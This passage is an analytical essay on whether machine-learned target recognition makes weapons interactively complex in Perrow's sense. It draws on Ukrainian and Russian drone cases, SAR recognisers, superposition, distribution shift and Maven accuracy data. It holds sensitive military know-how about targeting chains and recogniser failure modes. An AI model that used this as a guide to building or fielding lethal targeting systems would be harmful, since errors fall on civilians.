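# Machine learning as a source of interactive complexity in weapons

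## Perrow's theory of accidents and the learned parts of a weapon

Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can interact in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected sequences that people cannot see or immediately understand. The term comes from *Normal Accidents* (1999), a study of industrial disasters by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, first published in 1984. Perrow argued that some systems will now and then fail in ways nobody foresaw, however well people design and run them. He wrote mostly about nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft and ships, but his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) also applies the theory to weapon systems.

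Engineers used to write the rules a missile followed to recognise a target and steer towards it. Increasingly, they train a neural network instead, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. It is an open question whether these networks make a weapon more interactively complex in Perrow's sense, and the answer affects which accidents testing can catch.

### Complexity and coupling

The second dimension of Perrow's theory is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack between parts that what happens in one quickly affects the next. In a tightly coupled system, nobody can pause the process, the steps come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Spare materials and staff are scarce. Designers must build in any buffers beforehand, because operators have little chance to improvise them during an emergency.

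A system can be tightly coupled or interactively complex without being both. In *Accidents, Normal*, a dam is tightly coupled but linear. Its parts affect one another in an expected and visible order, so people understand what is happening when one gives way, but they still cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments and courses affect each other in unplanned ways, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow's warning concerns systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, where the interactions confuse operators and the tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening. The two properties may not be fully independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling produces interactive complexity, because it increases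 the number of links through which a disturbance can spread.

Combining tight coupling with interactive complexity also creates a problem of command, according to a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. An organisation cannot fully provide both the central control and the local discretion that such a system needs. Tight coupling leaves no time to confer, so responses must be drilled and centrally controlled, but when interactions are complex, only the people close to the trouble can make sense of it, and they need the freedom to act on their own judgement.

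The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was Perrow's model case. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open, while instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. No gauge showed the level of coolant in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer, which was high. They therefore cut back the emergency water supply, as their training required, and over half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and thinks the staff would have coped easily with any one of them alone.

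In a system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an anticipated sequence. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) gives the example of an electrical surge that damages an airliner's wiring. Component failure accidents are far more common. Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because their possibility is inherent in the system's structure, but he stresses that they are rare.

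Engineers can find many potential component failure accidents by going through a design part by part and asking how each part might fail. Accidents caused by combinations of failures are much harder to find. If a machine has 1,000 parts and each can fail in one way, there are 1,000 single failures to examine, but about 166 million combinations of three and 41 billion combinations of four. Nobody checks them all, so engineers rely on knowing which parts can affect which others, and interactive complexity makes that harder to know.

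Perrow's accident types do not depend on the size of the disaster. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion or the *Exxon Valdez* spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. Dulac and colleagues object to his categories, pointing out that accidents can happen when no part has failed but working parts interact unsafely. This objection is relevant to trained software because a network can give a wrong answer without anything having broken.

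A system can be complicated without being interactively complex. Perrow classes the production of F-16 fighters as linear, though it is far from simple, and considers the jet engine more linear than the piston engine it replaced. He treats interactive complexity as a matter of degree, because linear interactions far outnumber complex ones even in the most complex systems. A neural network with millions of internal numbers is complicated, but that alone does not show that it adds interactive complexity to the weapon around it. A newer and more sophisticated part can even reduce interactive complexity, as the jet engine did.

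Perrow instead looks for eight features, each of which has an opposite in linear systems. They appear below with a short gloss.

| Feature of complex systems | What it means | Opposite in linear systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Parts sit so close that trouble in one reaches another with no functional tie to it | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections | Several parts depend on one source, and all suffer when it fails | Each part has its own connection |
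| Interconnected subsystems | One subsystem's output or by-product feeds another, as when a plant reuses waste heat | Subsystems work separately |
| Limited substitutions | Few other parts, materials or people can fill a gap | Replacements are easy to find |
| Feedback loops | A later stage acts back on an earlier one | Few such loops exist |
| Multiple and interacting controls | One control changes several things, and controls alter each other's effects | Each control has a single purpose |
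| Indirect information | Operators infer the state of the system from substitute measurements | Operators observe the state directly |
| Limited understanding | People know that a process works without fully knowing why | People understand the process thoroughly |

The pressurizer reading at Three Mile Island was an example of indirect information. Perrow illustrates proximity with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but they were close enough together for the oil to get through.

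### From sensor to steering

Applying Perrow's theory to a weapon requires knowing what its parts do. A weapon that finds and hits a target passes information from a sensor through detection, classification, tracking and a decision to engage, and then to guidance. At each stage, designers can use either a rule-based component, whose behaviour engineers write out as explicit logic, thresholds or templates, or a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

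In outline, the designers fix the general form of a calculation but leave open many of its values, called weights, which determine how much each piece of the input counts. During training, a computer runs the calculation on an example with a known answer, such as a picture that somebody has labelled "tank". It measures how far the output is from the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for each example in the collection, usually many times over. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes one such collection, open to Ukrainian defence companies, of 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

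Once training is over, the weights normally stay fixed until someone retrains the model. Inference is the use of the trained model on new input, as when the drone's computer runs the calculation on a fresh camera frame. The model is a function *f*(*x*, *w*) of an input *x* and weights *w*. Training looks for a *w* that makes the average error on the examples small, and inference computes *f*(*x*, *w*) for an *x* that may never have occurred in training. Unlike a hand-written rule, the weights contain no statement an engineer can read to find out what the system treats as a tank.

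The sensor is a camera, thermal imager, radar or similar device that turns light, heat or radio echoes into numbers. Rule-based processing uses fixed formulas to adjust brightness and remove noise. A learned version runs the raw image through a neural network trained on pairs of poor and good images, and it may add detail that fits the training examples but that the sensor never recorded.

Detection means finding places in the image that may contain something of interest. A simple rule marks every patch that is hotter than its surroundings by a set margin. A learned detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score.

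Classification assigns the object to a kind, such as truck, tank or tractor. A rule-based classifier measures the object's length, outline or heat pattern and compares the result with stored templates. If the comparison goes wrong, an engineer can usually see which measurement failed to match. A learned classifier uses many layers of weighted sums to compute a score for every kind it was trained on. Some popular networks, including the YOLO family, detect and classify in a single pass, so no one can inspect the output of detection before classification begins.

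Tracking follows the same object from one frame to the next. A rule-based tracker either uses the object's last position and speed to predict where it will be and looks for the best match nearby, or follows a patch of strong contrast. A learned tracker uses a network trained to recognize the object after it has turned, changed size or passed behind a tree.

The decision to engage can depend on written conditions, such as that the object belongs to a permitted class, that it lies inside a permitted area, and that a person has given approval. A trained model could instead rank or choose targets. The two approaches can also be combined in a way that is easy to overlook. Anyone can read the rule "engage if the score exceeds 0.9", but a learned component produces the score, so the rule is only as reliable as the score.

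Guidance turns the target's position into steering. Many missiles use a law called proportional navigation, *a* = *N* × *V* × *r*, where *a* is the sideways acceleration, *V* the speed at which missile and target approach each other, *r* the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates, and *N* a constant, typically between 3 and 5. Engineers can use this law to calculate how the missile will respond to a given track. The alternative is a learned control policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings into steering or manoeuvre commands.

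### What is learned in the weapons of 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence of learning in weapons now in use concerns the middle of this chain, and it is recent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that both Russia and Ukraine had struggled to bring machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones on fibre-optic cables instead. The war newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on Ukraine's short-range explosive drones to 2025, and on its longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

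By August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use against enemy targets. The ministry says that neural networks recognise equipment and people, and computer vision then holds the target during the approach, so a drone can finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The ministry has good reason to give a large number, and "AI and computer vision" may include trackers that use no machine learning, but the recognition step is clearly learned. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average range of onboard target recognition in combat at about 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

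The most advanced Russian case is the V2U, a small drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that it runs a trained YOLOv5 network on an Nvidia computer and searches for, identifies and selects targets by itself. The drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, which an operator could have used to reach them, but those recovered in October and November had none. How much the network does is less certain. CSIS describes the recognition as resting on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is odd for a type of network that normally outputs class labels.

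Counts of "AI drones" are a poor guide to how many learned components are in the field. Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that initially cost around $300, is one example. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the better-known Lancet. Every mass-produced Molniya variant has what CSIS calls basic AI, but the operator picks the target, and the software then follows a moving, contrast-rich object without classifying it. A programmer could write such a tracker without any machine learning.

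The American example is the Hornet, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle before it attacks) made by Perennial Autonomy. It flew in a demonstration at a US Marine exercise in California in July 2026, and Ukraine has used more than 10,000 of them in about three months. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes an AI-enabled optical system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. These are three links of the chain, though it is unclear from "AI-enabled" which of them depend on training.

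The evidence of machine learning is weakest for guidance. These accounts describe vision software that passes a target to the steering system, and this works just as well with a conventional guidance law. They do not establish that a learned control policy flies any of these weapons.

Weapons with learned software also differ in who chooses the target. Some of this software only advises people. The Ukrainian ministry's Avengers software marks equipment in the video streams of the military's DELTA system. It finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown and takes 2.2 seconds for each item, but a person watches the same video and the marks don't trigger a weapon. In a V2U without a modem, the software selects the target and nobody can call the weapon back.

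Most of the Ukrainian drones fall between these cases. The ministry states that a human operator makes the final decision on targets, and a Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls what exists "task-level autonomy". But after the operator has locked on, the drone may be on its own. According to Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, the drones use machine learning in the final several hundred metres before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link is down, the attack meets most of Perrow's criteria for tight coupling during that time, because it cannot be paused, its steps cannot be reordered, and nothing can replace a part that fails.

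In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) names these differences. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops and waits for human approval. In supervised operation, it carries on unless a person intervenes, and in fully autonomous operation, no person can intervene in time. Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, but the V2U has probably made that out of date. He applied Perrow's theory to them and concluded that careful design and testing can make normal accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

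His argument, however, is about autonomy, which does not require learning. A munition that homes in on any radar transmitting at a listed frequency selects its own target by a simple rule. The Avengers software is learned, but it does not select targets. If an autonomous weapon with a trained network has a system accident, the cause may be the absence of a human, the speed of events or the ordinary complexity of its software, and the network may have contributed nothing that a rule-based part would not have.

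To isolate the contribution of learning, suppose that a weapon's six links each work 98 times in 100, and that a failure at one doesn't change the odds at the others. The chance that all six work is then the product of the separate chances, about 89 percent. If the designers replace one rule-based link with a trained network that is right only 95 times in 100, the chance drops to about 86 percent. The weapon is less reliable, but the designers can measure the loss and plan for it, and the resulting accidents would be component failure accidents.

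The calculation does not hold if the network connects the links in ways the designers did not know about, so that a small fault in one place changes what happens in another. Unreliable parts do not always interact in this way. *Accidents, Normal* notes that many computer systems failed over the date when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. Does replacing rules with training add unplanned interactions to a weapon, or only a part with an error rate?

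## How a neural network recognises a target and why its errors are hard to locate

A trained network could add unplanned interactions to a weapon either inside its own calculation or between itself and the weapon's other parts. The calculation is easiest to understand by comparing the network with the kind of recogniser it replaces, and radar has well-documented examples of both. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground, in any weather and at night. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how, starting in the 2010s, the field moved from features that engineers designed to features that networks learn.

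### Matching a template

In the 1990s, Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts built a recogniser for SAIP, a US military project to help analysts find vehicles in radar images. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes its three stages. The first detected objects that were much brighter than their surroundings. The second measured each object, including its length, width and diameter, and rejected any that scored too low for likeness to a vehicle. The third compared the remaining objects with stored templates, each an average radar image of one type of vehicle from one direction. Each type had 72 templates, one for every 5 degrees.

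The comparison used the mean squared error. If *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the new image, *t*ᵢ its brightness in the template and *N* the number of pixels, then

*E* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

The recogniser chose the type with the smallest error, though it could also return "unknown". *E* is a sum of one term per pixel, so an engineer can display the terms as a picture and see which part of the vehicle differs from the template.

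One test shows how useful this is. The laboratory made its T-72 templates from a single tank and tried the recogniser on two others. One carried fuel drums on its rear, and the recogniser labelled 39 of its 255 images "unknown". The other lacked the original tank's side skirts, but the recogniser labelled only 4 of its 251 images "unknown". The drums are the likely cause of the difference, and an engineer could check by looking at the pixels at the back of the tank.

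Dividing the system into stages also makes its errors easier to locate. In a test with 30 square kilometres of clutter, the detector found 95 percent of the targets and raised about 30 false alarms per square kilometre. The measuring stage cut the false alarms to about 1 per square kilometre, while the share of targets retained fell to 90 percent. Template matching cut the false alarms further, to about 0.1, and the share of targets fell to 80 percent. When the system misses a tank, someone can look up which stage rejected it and which threshold it failed to reach.

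The recogniser was right 93.9 percent of the time with images that showed details of 0.3 metres, but only 45.4 percent of the time at 1 metre. Although labelled "rule-based", it relied partly on data, since its templates were averages of real images and the engineers fitted some of the weights in the measuring stage to examples. But the engineers had chosen what to measure and how to compare it, so they could state what each number in the system meant.

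### From pixels to a probability

In *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Furukawa (2018) replaced all three stages with a single network. It classified 2,409 of 2,420 test images (99.55 percent) correctly. This is much higher than the templates' score, but the tests were different. Furukawa's test images of the T-72 show the same tank as the training images, from an angle two degrees lower. Novak and colleagues tested their system on other tanks of the same type and added two vehicles for which it had no templates.

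Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums, first of the pixels in small patches and then of the previous layer's outputs, and sets any negative total to zero. This last step makes the effect of one pixel depend on others. Suppose a unit computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). Raising *x*₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 if *x*₂ is 1, but has no effect if *x*₂ is 0. A pixel's contribution therefore has no single value, unlike in the template's sum, where each pixel has its own term.

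Many classifiers turn the final scores, one *z* for each class, into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ

Here e is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The table shows the calculation for an invented case with three classes.

| Class | Score *z* | e^*z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4.0 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
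| Truck | 2.0 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Tractor | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

If the weapon accepts a target only when the probability of a tank is above 90 percent, it rejects this one. Suppose that in the next frame dust hides the wheels, and the truck score drops to 1.0 while the other two scores stay the same. The probability of a tank becomes 54.6 / 60.0, or 91 percent, and the weapon accepts the target, even though the tank score has not changed. An engineer who wants to know why the weapon accepted the target would have to look at the truck score, and then at everything in the network that contributed to it.

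Softmax also discards how high the scores are overall. Subtracting 10 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between scores count. An object that fits none of the classes can therefore still be given an 84 percent probability of being a tank. The template recogniser could report a poor match, and it returned "unknown" for 438 of the 499 images of the two vehicles missing from its library. Some networks, including YOLOv5, the type used in the Russian V2U drone, convert each class score separately, so a lower truck score would not by itself raise the tank's probability, although the scores still come from the same layers.

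Furukawa remarks that people find it difficult to verify a network's class scores, and so designed the network to produce a labelled image showing the position, type and front of each vehicle. An analyst can then see the network's answer, but not which features of the radar image it used to reach that answer. High accuracy does not show this either. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on the same public collection of radar images with the vehicles blanked out, and it still identified the correct vehicle type out of ten 73.3 percent of the time from the surrounding ground.

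### A yardstick for taking systems apart

The common claim that a neural network cannot be divided into parts has to be judged against a standard. One such standard is near-decomposability, which the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run.

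Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, those within a room level out in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building. Simon thought that most natural and social systems are roughly like this, which is largely why people can understand them. People might be unable to understand a system in which everything affects everything else about equally, because nobody could remember or calculate all the interactions.

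Another of his examples shows why boundaries between parts make errors easier to find. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting. The intermediate results of the SAIP recogniser work like those clicks, because they allow each stage to be checked separately. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) describes how machine translation lost such checks. Older systems labelled the words, translated them and then built the grammatical forms, and each step could be checked before a single network replaced them all.

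Two findings suggest that an engineer often cannot trace a network's error back through its layers to the unit that caused it. An engineer could do this if the layers and units, which look like natural parts, were parts in Simon's sense.

One reason errors are hard to locate is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a gun barrel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than a network has dimensions, or roughly, more features than it has units. Each feature is then a pattern spread over several units, and each unit helps represent several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes a unit that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and proper names. An engineer who found this unit unusually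 active would not know which of these inputs had caused the activity.

When features share units, a network can miss two features that appear together, even though it would register either one alone. Suppose that two units must store three features: a barrel, fuel drums and a camouflage net. The values of the two units give a point on a plane, and each feature has its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction, and sets negative readings to zero. If only the barrel is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the barrel remains. If the barrel and the drums are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A layer that needs at least 0.75 to register a feature then registers neither.

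Features can share directions because most are absent from most images, so they rarely collide. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are well suited to sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. Sharing among rare features saves space, but the collisions then occur in combinations of uncommon things, which tests are least likely to include. This is a small version of Perrow's pattern, in which two conditions that are harmless separately cause a failure together.

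The other finding is self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced for a different prompt. When they disabled certain layers, a later layer contributed more to the right answer, and other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

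Self-repair makes a network more robust. In Perrow's terms, it provides a substitute for a failed part, which complex systems usually lack. But it also makes the most natural way of finding a fault, switching off a suspect layer, unreliable. If the wrong answer remains, the layer may have had nothing to do with the error, or it may have caused the error and another layer has now taken over.

McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to each weight, and can read or change every value while it runs. But they don't know what those values mean. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, knew what a coolant level was but had no gauge for it. Of Perrow's eight features, limited understanding therefore describes a network's inner workings much better than indirect information does.

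### Evidence that networks do come apart

Other results suggest that networks have more internal order than superposition and self-repair imply. McGrath and colleagues themselves describe the layers of their model as relatively loosely coupled. Disabling one layer affected only a few later layers, and layers of the same kind hardly changed, except for the one that compensated. They also cite earlier research on image classifiers, which found that layers often do not depend on one another and that a deep network of the type studied behaves like a collection of shallower ones.

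Researchers have also worked out what some parts of networks do, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews their work. In image networks, early layers detect edges and deeper ones respond to more complex patterns. From 2020, a research programme called Circuits tried to explain image networks as features connected by understandable steps. Researchers later found circuits in language models for tasks such as repeating an earlier pattern in a text or working out which person a sentence refers to. By mid-2024, a method called the sparse autoencoder could extract features from language models with billions of weights. It tries to undo superposition by training a second network to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

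These successes are partial. Barez and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that people do not understand how neural networks work and cannot reliably control what they do. A mapped circuit explains how a network performs one task, but an engineer investigating a missed tank needs to explain one particular wrong answer, which may not involve any circuit that anyone has mapped.

Findings about language models may also apply only partly to the recogniser in a drone, which is much smaller and usually has a different design. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference can matter. It found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. This happens even when no part of the network has been disabled, and it develops during training. The other two families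 did not show this effect, and the paper cites work on image networks in which the contributions of different layers reinforced each other instead.

The evidence from vision on the whole gives more support to the idea that a network has separable parts. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that classic studies of image networks found channels that detect a single concept, but adds that superposition blurs the meaning of individual units and makes circuits harder to reconstruct. In radar, *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) splits a recogniser into a step that extracts features from the image and a step that uses them to choose a class. The decision step can be fairly readable if it is kept simple, but the extraction step often remains opaque.

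"Non-decomposable" is therefore too strong a term. Units are poor parts by Simon's standard, because one unit can serve unrelated features. Layers meet the standard somewhat better, at least in some networks. An engineer can expect to learn something by examining the inside of a learned recogniser, but cannot count on tracing a given error, such as the one involving the fuel drums on the T-72, to one place.

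### A tangled network in a simple weapon

Bianchi and colleagues apply Perrow's *Normal Accidents* to AI. They treat deep networks as highly complex systems because their outputs are hard to interpret, and they mention the 175 billion weights of the language model GPT-3. This argument combines two separate claims. The first is that the network is internally entangled, so that its units and layers affect each other in ways people cannot easily follow. The second is that the weapon is interactively complex, so that its sensor, recogniser, tracker, guidance and warhead can affect each other in ways nobody planned.

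The first claim does not imply the second. Let *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*) be the network's output, given input *x* and weights *w*. The rest of the weapon computes an action *a* = *g*(*y*, *u*), where *u* stands for everything else that affects the action, such as speed and position. However complicated *f* is, it can influence the action only through *y*. Suppose that *y* has three possible values, "tank", "not a tank" and "unknown", and that the rest of the weapon has four modes: searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. Engineers then have 12 combinations of output and mode to check, however many weights the network has.

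In Simon's building, this network would be a room divided by thin partitions and enclosed by a well-insulated outer wall. Nobody can predict the temperature of a particular cubicle, but the other rooms are affected only by the temperature of the room as a whole. Similarly, a human spotter's brain is far harder to analyse than any drone's software, but if the spotter can only press "yes" or "no", the weapon has to handle only two signals, either of which may be wrong.

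The mistakes of such a network lead to component failure accidents. If the network classifies a tractor as a tank and the weapon attacks it, engineers may be unable to tell which units produced the wrong answer, but they can easily follow how that answer led to the attack.

The argument holds only if the recogniser's output is narrow and is its only connection to the rest of the weapon. Many recognisers also pass on the position and size of a box, and a tracker or guidance system may respond to every small movement of that box. If the weapon then turns, the camera's next image changes, so the recogniser's output affects its next input. Scharre counts a weapon's interactions with its environment as well as those within it, and a narrow output does not limit the interactions with the environment.

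Parts can also fail together without sending each other signals. Suppose the network is wrong in 5 frames out of 100 and the tracker fails in 2 out of 100. If the failures are independent, both occur in 1 frame out of 1,000. But the two parts use the same camera, and if the tracker fails only in frames that also mislead the network, both fail in 2 frames out of 100, which is 20 times as often. The shared image connects the two failures, and it would also do so if the recogniser used templates instead of a neural network.

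Internal entanglement does make such a connection harder to anticipate. To judge whether two parts will fail together, engineers need to know when each one fails. They could have predicted, before running any test, that the template recogniser would have trouble with a tank carrying fuel drums. With a trained network, they mostly have to find the conditions for failure by testing, and the tests cover only the images that somebody thought to collect.

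## Errors on unusual inputs

Training lowers a network's average error on its training examples but does not limit its error on other inputs. A weapon can encounter unfamiliar inputs because the weather or terrain has changed, or because an opponent has deliberately altered the scene. A network can also fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person if it relies on something that merely appeared alongside the target in the training images.

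### New weather, terrain and viewing angles

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In the mildest cases, only the proportions of familiar conditions change. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of tanks in clear weather and 40 percent in snow. If 2 percent of the test images show snow, it misses 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.7 percent overall. In a winter when 80 percent of the images show snow, it misses 33 percent, although the network has not changed. Engineers can calculate this beforehand if they tested both conditions, but not if a condition was absent from the tests, because they don't know its error rate.

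The best-known accuracy figures for military machine learning come from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017 and uses the technology to find objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's accuracy could drop to 30 percent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was searching for a new type of object. Bloomberg does not say how many images these figures were based on, or whether the soldiers and the software were shown the same ones.

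Katrina Manson, who reported that story and later wrote a book about Maven, gave more detail in an interview with The Wire China. Algorithms that worked well enough in deserts fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and they were useless for assessing damage because they could not tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. These figures do not isolate the effect of snow, because the terrain and vehicles changed along with the weather.

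Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle and changed only the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down at the ground. Each run used 230 images per type. At the angle used in training, the network was right 83 to 89 percent of the time. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

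Current detectors for ordinary cameras also do poorly on unfamiliar military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 new military videos. One of the families was YOLOv5, the type in the Russian V2U drone. The detectors only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", yet the best only approached an average precision of 30 percent. Average precision combines how well a detector finds objects, places boxes accurately and avoids false alarms, so it is not the percentage of objects found.

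The teams filmed from the ground in snowy Norway and from the air in France, so the test cannot separate the effect of the snow from the effect of the viewpoint. Many of the objects were also small or partly hidden. The V2U's designers presumably trained their network on military images, which should help it.

Switching to another type of sensor does not remove the problem. Infrared cameras depend less on daylight, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts within and between infrared datasets collected by drones.

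### What snow does to a list of alarms

A detector's hit rate is a poor measure of how reliable its alarms are. Suppose an area contains 20 targets and 5,000 civilian vehicles, and snow makes a detector miss more targets and flag more civilian vehicles.

| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets found | 90% | 60% |
| Share of civilian vehicles flagged | 1% | 3% |
| True alarms | 18 | 12 |
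| False alarms | 50 | 150 |
| Chance that an alarm is a real target | 26% | 7% |

The last row shows true alarms as a share of all alarms. Even in clear weather, most alarms are false, because civilian vehicles outnumber targets by 250 to 1. In snow, a weapon that attacked the first vehicle it flagged would hit a civilian one about 93 times in 100. If an analyst checked the alarms instead, at 30 seconds each, the work would take 34 minutes in clear weather and 81 in snow.

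The rise in false alarms does more harm here than the missed targets. If snow only lowered the share of targets found, 19 percent of the alarms would still be real, compared with 11 percent if it only raised the share of civilian vehicles flagged. Bloomberg's figures for Maven cover how often it identified a tank but not how often it flagged something else.

This difference may also explain two seemingly conflicting accounts of Maven's early performance. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of its early detections were wrong. Both can be true if the first number is the share of objects found and the second is the share of alarms that were false.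 Such a detector can still be useful. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that correlated with the label in the training data but is not reliably connected to the target. Suppose 95 percent of the training images of tanks show grass and 95 percent of the truck images show gravel. A network that uses only the ground will classify 95 percent of these images correctly. If the vehicles' blurred outlines allow only 90 percent accuracy, training will favour the ground, because it measures error and does not specify which pixels to use. When tanks later drive onto gravel, the network will label them as trucks.

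The most famous example, a tank classifier that supposedly learned the tanks' surroundings, may never have existed. *Incident 29*, an entry in a database of AI failures, calls the story "potentially apocryphal". Radar research provides better evidence. Using MSTAR, a collection of radar images from the late 1990s, Shaya found that a network can identify most vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. He traces the problem's discovery to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods exploited background clutter shared by the training and test images.

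*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the effect to the texture of the clutter and the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to it. It adds that MSTAR normally hides the fault because its test images show the same ground as its training images, so a network that has learned to recognize the ground still passes the test.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer collection to replace MSTAR, covering 40 vehicle types in several scenes. Shaya used it to test the effect of a change in ground, training networks on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and then testing them in factory, urban and woodland scenes, where guessing would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

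| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| The ground, with the vehicle blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| The vehicle, with the outer ground blanked out | 94.7% | 30.8% |

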